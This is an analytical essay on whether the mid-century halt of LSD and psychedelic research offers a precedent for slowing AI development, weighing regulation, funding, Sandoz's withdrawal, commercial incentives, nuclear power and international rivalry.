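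Under Article 7 of the 1971 UN convention, other countries may allow only authorized people to use Schedule I drugs, and only in medical or scientific institutions that the government controls or has specifically approved. Anyone who makes, distributes or possesses the drugs needs a special licence or prior authorization. Researchers may receive only as much as they need and must keep records of how they use it, and both governments must approve any shipment between countries. Studies are still allowed, but meeting these conditions takes time and money before the first volunteer arrives.

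It is hard to tell how many people these rules deterred. In a 1972 survey of magazine readers interested in psychedelics, 81% called government red tape a large obstacle. FDA officials replied that hardly anyone was applying, which they attributed to disillusionment with the drugs. They also said that plenty of researchers were studying marijuana under the same schedule. The marijuana comparison is a good argument, but the lack of applications is weaker evidence, because people who expect a long and expensive process may never apply.

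Lack of money was probably a bigger obstacle. Sandoz had withdrawn, and companies rather than researchers normally took a drug through approval. Once the NIMH also stopped funding studies, even a registered researcher with a sound proposal had no obvious way to pay for it.

Stigma had been building since the 1960s. Nineteen psychedelic researchers surveyed in 1966, soon after Life magazine ran a sensational article on LSD, reported that such coverage made volunteers less willing to take part, patients more anxious and staff more cautious.

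The field also lost people who knew how to do the work. Stolaroff's foundation had employed laymen partly because so few therapists had both psychiatric training and experience with psychedelics. It described the therapy as an art that people could learn only by taking part in it. At Spring Grove, therapists took LSD as part of their training. A young psychiatrist in 1980 had almost nowhere to learn this legally.

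Human studies resumed around 1990 with the drugs still in Schedule I, so the schedule alone can't have kept the field closed. The later clinical revival did not depend on federal money. Passie and van Elk cite a review that found no federal health funding for psychedelic clinical trials from 2006 to 2020, when researchers relied largely on donations. Schedule I may still have lengthened the halt by several years. A determined researcher with private money could work despite it, but for a long time there were few such researchers and little private money.

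The EA Forum exchange about rerunning American history from 1960 comes from a question session with three guests. The journalist Michael Pollan wrote the paragraph about why the research stopped. Either Matthew Johnson, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins, or the investor Tim Ferriss wrote the other paragraph, which gives the 70% estimate. That estimate is a guess about drug law, offered without reasons, and it is weak evidence about research if drug law was only a small part of what stopped it.

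Pollan thinks LSD could have been placed in Schedule II or III and the research could have continued. That placement would have required an accepted medical use, which in practice meant an approved application, and nobody had filed one. He also emphasizes President Nixon's hostility to LSD, but Nixon took office almost three years after Sandoz recalled the drug. Pollan's suggestion that researchers should have fought harder is a little unfair to Abramson, who fought for two years and lost because he couldn't get one company's permission.

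### How much regulation explains

If Congress had passed the drug laws of 1965 to 1970 but not the Drug Amendments of 1962, Abramson would not have needed Sandoz's data, and he already had a stock of LSD. Sandoz could have sought approval without controlled trials. If it had succeeded, LSD would have had an accepted medical use and probably stayed out of Schedule I. But Sandoz might not have sought approval, because its patent was about to run out.

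Research would probably have shrunk to almost nothing even if Congress had passed the Drug Amendments and none of the later laws. Abramson and Stolaroff would still have lost their INDs, the patent would still have expired, and the trial results would still have been disappointing. The NIMH would still have had good reason to stop funding the research by 1974. Without the later laws, Sandoz might have left more slowly, and newcomers in the 1980s would have faced less paperwork.

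Regulation therefore explains a good part of the halt, mostly through a law on testing medicines that Congress passed because of thalidomide. The laws aimed at drug abuse did more to prolong the halt than to start it. The 1962 testing rules made the whole field depend on one manufacturer, and they did so much damage only because that manufacturer first restricted access and then left.

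## Commercial incentives and other differences from AI

The argument's third premise is that AI resembles psychedelic research in the respects that matter, but their commercial incentives differ. Sandoz gave LSD away, while AI companies are committing hundreds of billions of dollars to products they already sell.

### What LSD was worth to its maker

In a letter of 23 August 1965, A. Cerletti, the head of Sandoz's pharmaceutical department, explained the company's policy on LSD. He wrote that patents had fully protected the drug since 1938, but that Sandoz soon realized it couldn't exploit LSD in the usual commercial way because of the properties that made it remarkable. The company instead supplied LSD free to qualified researchers around the world and in many cases helped pay for their work. Albert Hofmann, the Sandoz chemist who first made LSD, reprinted the letter in his memoir, *LSD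 my problem child* (1979).

A company abandoning a product has reason to understate its value. But Sandoz never applied to sell LSD in the United States while it held the patents, which is consistent with the letter.

By the 1960s LSD had become a burden to Sandoz. Health authorities wanted methods for detecting it in blood and urine, and people around the world wrote to the company about accidents and crimes. The managing director told Hofmann, "I would rather you had not discovered LSD." Cerletti announced in the letter that Sandoz would immediately stop making and distributing the drug, but the company kept its American investigators until the following April, so its departure was less sudden than it must have seemed to them.

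The treatment also gave companies little to sell. According to *The Pharmacology and Clinical Applications of Psychedelic Medicines Within Midwifery Practice*, the good results in 1960s trials typically came from one or two doses, whereas patients usually take antidepressants every day. Psycholytic therapy took more sessions, but still required far fewer doses than a daily pill.

A drug taken in only a few doses can still be profitable, though, because a company can charge a lot for each dose if nobody else may sell the drug. Compass and Usona are now competing to sell psilocybin, which patients would also take only a few times, and Parrish expects price, insurance coverage and access to decide which of them does better.

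The lack of patents was probably the larger obstacle. The accepted manuscript of *Psychiatry & the psychedelic drugs. Past, present & future*, by Rucker, Iliff and Nutt (2017), includes their exchange with a reviewer who asked who would pay for trials of generic drugs. The reviewer wrote that companies pay only when they have a firm claim to the intellectual property. The three replied that psilocybin had attracted enough money for Phase 3 trials anyway, but wouldn't give details because they were commercially sensitive.

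Donors had paid for most of the earlier trials. Hall's *The 21st Century Revival of Therapeutic Research on Classic Psychedelic Drugs* names several, including the Silicon Valley philanthropists Bob Wallace and John Gilmore. Hall attributes the drug industry's absence to expired patents. For-profit companies arrived after promising Phase 2 results and a favourable FDA designation, and in 2020 Compass patented a process for making psilocybin. UAB's *U.S. government funds first therapeutic psilocybin research in 50 years* also describes a revival funded by philanthropy and private investment. Passie and van Elk suspect that a lack of money shaped the treatment itself, since a short course with one or two doses is cheaper to test.

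*Why was early therapeutic research on psychedelic drugs abandoned?*, also by Hall, lists the industry's lack of interest in funding trials among the reasons the research ended. If that is right, this lack of interest helped cause the halt, as well as setting the case apart from AI. It would also mean that regulators were restricting a field that hardly any company was trying to sustain.

### What AI is worth to its developers

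Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Fortune reported the figures, from a securities filing, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Because it made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, much of the incentive is profit it still hopes to earn.

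The spending commitments may matter more than the revenue. Sandoz could hand its remaining LSD to a government agency and stop selling the drug. A company that has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of computing needs future sales to pay for it, and would presumably fight a law that threatened those sales.

Research on other technologies suggests that the difference in profit matters. Clancy's *How to Impede Technological Progress* reviews studies of policies that slowed research and finds that cutting the profit from inventions seems to work better than raising the cost of research. In 2001, for example, the US government stopped funding work on new lines of human embryonic stem cells. American citations to the core papers fell from about 80% of a comparison level to about 40%, but roughly recovered by 2004 as scientists found private or state money, or foreign partners. By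 contrast, when competition from generic drugs made a type of treatment less profitable, companies began fewer early trials of new compounds for it.

People who want to slow AI can take some encouragement from this, because a government can change how profitable something is, for instance by making developers pay for the harm their systems cause. But Clancy also finds that such policies mostly drive out the weaker researchers and have the least effect on the leaders, and in AI the leaders are the ones that advocates of a slowdown most want to slow. The history of LSD research fits that pattern, since private doctors lost access in 1963 while the well-funded team at Spring Grove continued until 1976.

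### Grace's reply and nuclear power

Grace argues that incentives are finite and that people often overcome them, though she doesn't deny that AI is lucrative. Of her examples, nuclear power supports this better than LSD does. Korzekwa (2023) writes in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that blocking nuclear power has sometimes cost countries tens of billions of dollars a year. In the United States, safety oversight raised the cost of building a plant tenfold.

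Restrictions on nuclear power also weakened the commercial incentive to build it over time. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by the same fraction. After that, because of regulation and public opposition, engineers built fewer plants and learned less from them, and costs rose. A government that slows a technology early may therefore face less commercial pressure later. This would be harder to repeat with AI, which companies already sell on a large scale.

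The sums for nuclear power are much closer to those for AI, but still smaller. AI Impacts estimates that countries gave up value of up to $10 billion a year by resisting nuclear power, and Anthropic's revenue for one quarter is higher than that. This is only a rough guide to scale, because revenue and forgone value are different quantities.

Korzekwa thinks a more serious problem with all of the group's cases is that it's unclear who could have made money from the technology. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which no company can charge for. He expected the value of AI to be easier to capture, and cited Microsoft's then-recent $10 billion investment in OpenAI as a sign that some companies agreed. Anthropic's sales since then support his expectation.

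### Whether anyone resisted a temptation

To meet the AI Impacts definition, someone must have given up a large gain because of harm to others. Sandoz is the most natural candidate, but its motives were mixed. In his letter, Cerletti expressed concern for other people, calling LSD abuse a serious threat to public health in some parts of the world, but the company was also protecting itself.

Sandoz's self-protection was especially plain in Britain. Spencer (1966), a psychiatrist at Powick Hospital, complained in the British Medical Journal that the managing director of Sandoz's British company had justified withdrawing LSD mainly by the need to protect the company's good name. The director had acknowledged that very little LSD had been used in Britain, almost all of it by psychiatrists in recognized institutions. Powick had used the drug for 14 years, had opened a special £10,000 unit for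 it in 1958, and had 20 patients in treatment when Sandoz cut off the supply without notice.

A motive of self-protection shouldn't by itself disqualify the halt of psychedelic research as a case, because public concern about a harm often works by creating bad consequences for whoever causes it. Korzekwa thinks that if Pfizer had deliberately infected volunteers with COVID-19 in defiance of regulators and medical ethics, it would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived as a company. AI Impacts still counts vaccine challenge trials as a resisted temptation.

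Sandoz doesn't meet the other half of the definition, because it had little to gain. The US government is a slightly better candidate. Most of the harm it feared would have fallen on its own citizens, but the same is true of a nuclear accident, and AI Impacts counts the countries that turned down nuclear power as examples. The government gave up a treatment that had done poorly in controlled trials. If psilocybin turns out to be valuable, the loss was larger than anyone knew, but officials in 1970 can hardly have been tempted by results that didn't exist yet. The psychedelic halt is at best a weak example of what AI Impacts is looking for.

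### The arguments under Grace's essays

Readers of Grace's essays have debated the same comparison without mentioning LSD. Under the 2022 essay, one commenter wrote that stigma, cost and red tape "reliably and provably" slow technology down, and cited fusion, space travel, electric cars and drug research. Another commenter doubted that these examples apply to AI. Fusion needs huge specialized machines, whereas people can do a lot of AI work with modest equipment, and the large computers some AI needs have many other paying uses. Space travel slowed because governments stopped investing, which would be hard to arrange for AI.

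The second commenter found drug regulation more promising but suspected that it mainly blocks the use of new drugs, which is public and easy to police. Private investors might still be able to fund the research. The first commenter conceded that fusion had mostly lost its funding and wasn't sure that AI could lose its funding too.

A study of wartime patents that Clancy describes counts against the suspicion about private research. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep about one in 25 patent applications secret, which in effect barred them from selling the invention to anyone but the government. Companies that received more of these orders patented less in the same fields, even after the war. Blocking the use of an invention can evidently discourage the research behind it. An AI developer might be less discouraged than most, because it could profit from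 using a system in its own work without ever selling it.

A commenter on the 2026 essay accepted that people can stop some technologies but gave three reasons why AI is not one of them:

- The danger has little political salience. Scientists don't agree about it, and nobody can point to an example that would convince an outsider.
- Any policy that prevented superhuman AI would have massive and concrete economic costs.
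- Countries would have to coordinate quickly, all over the world.

The commenter wrote that none of Grace's examples has all three problems. Someone replied that many of them involve large costs or global coordination, so the disagreement must be about salience. They argued that the salience objection amounts to saying the warnings can't succeed because they haven't succeeded yet, and that public concern was rising fast. They added that societies have more often given up future gains than damaged their existing economies, and that nobody was proposing to take away today's AI models.

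LSD is a weak counterexample to this commenter's argument. Its dangers were highly salient in politics by 1966, when magazines covered them widely and a senator could understand a frightened teenager in a hospital without any theory. Stopping the research cost the economy almost nothing, and coordination was easy because one company could end its own distribution worldwide. The distinction between future gains and present damage is useful, but Anthropic's spending commitments blur it. A halt that left every current model in place could still do damage now if companies had already promised to pay for the growth it prevented.

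### One supplier and many developers

Sandoz's decision could drive American researchers out of the field because they depended on the company. No AI company is in that position. If one developer gave up, its competitors would probably hire its staff and take its customers.

But AI has bottlenecks elsewhere. According to an AI Impacts essay on long pauses, only one or a few companies in the world can do cutting-edge work at several stages of the supply chain. The LSD case offers some support, because it shows that a rule can create a bottleneck where the market has none. Sandoz's last patent had expired, a new fermentation process allowed mass production of the main ingredient, and chemical dealers were offering LSD from unknown sources. Researchers still needed Sandoz because the FDA required safety data that only Sandoz had.

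The owner of a bottleneck also has to be willing to cut off supply, or a government has to force the owner to do so. Sandoz was glad to be rid of LSD, but a company that earns most of its money from AI chips would want to keep selling them.

### Trials in hospitals and work on computers

A drug trial needs patients, doctors, a building and a supply of the drug. Even so, the FDA had trouble finding out what some LSD researchers were doing. Oram writes that in November 1964 the agency sent an undercover agent to Stolaroff's foundation to ask for treatment, but the agent got only a hint that something might be possible. AI research is harder to observe. Korzekwa points out that inspectors would soon recognize a nuclear power plant under construction, but might not be able to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine.

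American controls on cryptography are a discouraging precedent. The government classified encryption as a munition in 1954 and restricted its export. In 1996 a federal court ruled that a doctoral student's source code was protected speech, and by 2000 the government had dropped most restrictions on retail and open-source encryption software.

Advocates of regulation answer that the most capable AI systems need a lot of expensive hardware, which governments can track more easily than ideas. That seems right as long as the hardware is necessary, but better methods could reduce the amount a dangerous system needs.

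A halt in AI might also have to be more complete. Therapists like Leo Zeff went on giving psychedelics in secret, and the harm they could do was limited to their clients. Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case restrictions that worked as well as those on nuclear power would not be good enough.

### Rivalry between states

Governments could sign the UN convention of 1971 without worrying that rivals would overtake them in psychiatry, although psychedelics had interested military planners for a while. During the 1950s, Hall recounts, the US Army paid for studies of whether LSD could incapacitate enemy soldiers, and the CIA studied it as an aid to interrogating spies. Governments may well worry about falling behind in AI, and a treaty doesn't always remove that fear. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then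 secretly employed tens of thousands of people to work on biological weapons.

More encouragingly, states abandoned most of the more than 30 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. The AI Impacts essay adds that innovation usually depends on a few places with unusual concentrations of talent and money, so an industry that one country regulates out of existence often doesn't reappear in another. This offers some reassurance to a government considering acting alone, but less for AI than for most industries, because the United States and China both have strong developers and each would have to believe that the other had stopped.

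### Safety research

When human research with psychedelics shrank, researchers also lost chances to find out how dangerous the drugs were. A 1968 study reported chromosome damage in mice that had received LSD, and Hall thinks this report may have contributed to the ban. Better-controlled studies of people who used LSD failed to confirm the damage, but they appeared well after the ban. Korzekwa describes a similar problem in geoengineering, where opponents object to experiments because nobody has shown that the technology is safe, even though showing that would require experiments.

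A commenter on Grace's 2026 essay raised the same worry about AI. The commenter argued that slowing AI helps only if safety research doesn't slow down too, and suspected that government red tape might slow that research the most. Someone else thought regulation that heavy was unlikely.

A halt can be more selective, restricting one kind of research while leaving another open. In late 1967 a new federal committee began reviewing requests for LSD, and it approved 32 of the first 44. Nearly all the approved projects used animals or plants, and only two involved people. Clancy describes a similar result in chemistry. After a fatal accident led to stricter safety rules at the University of California, the laboratories that worked most with dangerous compounds published less about them, but their total output did not measurably fall.

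The line is harder to draw for AI, because researchers may need powerful systems to learn how to control them. Psychedelic researchers faced a milder form of this difficulty. Animal experiments could help explain how LSD acts on the brain, but could not predict whether a patient would panic.

### A case chosen for its outcome

Psychedelics are on these lists because the research stopped. A fairer test would start with fields that met similar alarm and follow all of them, including the ones that recovered. Amphetamines met much the same outcry as LSD but stayed in medical use, and American stem cell research dipped for about three years. Amphetamines had an established medical market and stem cell scientists found other funders, while LSD had no market and found no new sponsor. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that money helps a field survive public alarm. If so, the LSD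 case is a weaker guide to AI, which has strong commercial backing.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, argues that such restraint is more common than Griffiths's remark that the shutdown was "unprecedented in modern science" suggests. People remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they planned but never built, such as Edward Teller's bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, when its developers gave it up because of the risks.

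Maas is probably right that the lists are too short. That makes restraint in general look more achievable, but it doesn't make LSD a closer match for AI. He names several conditions that seem to have helped past restraint: a long path to an uncertain payoff with nothing profitable to sell on the way, a single institution in control, and public aversion. LSD had all of these by 1966, but he thinks AI has them only weakly or not at all.
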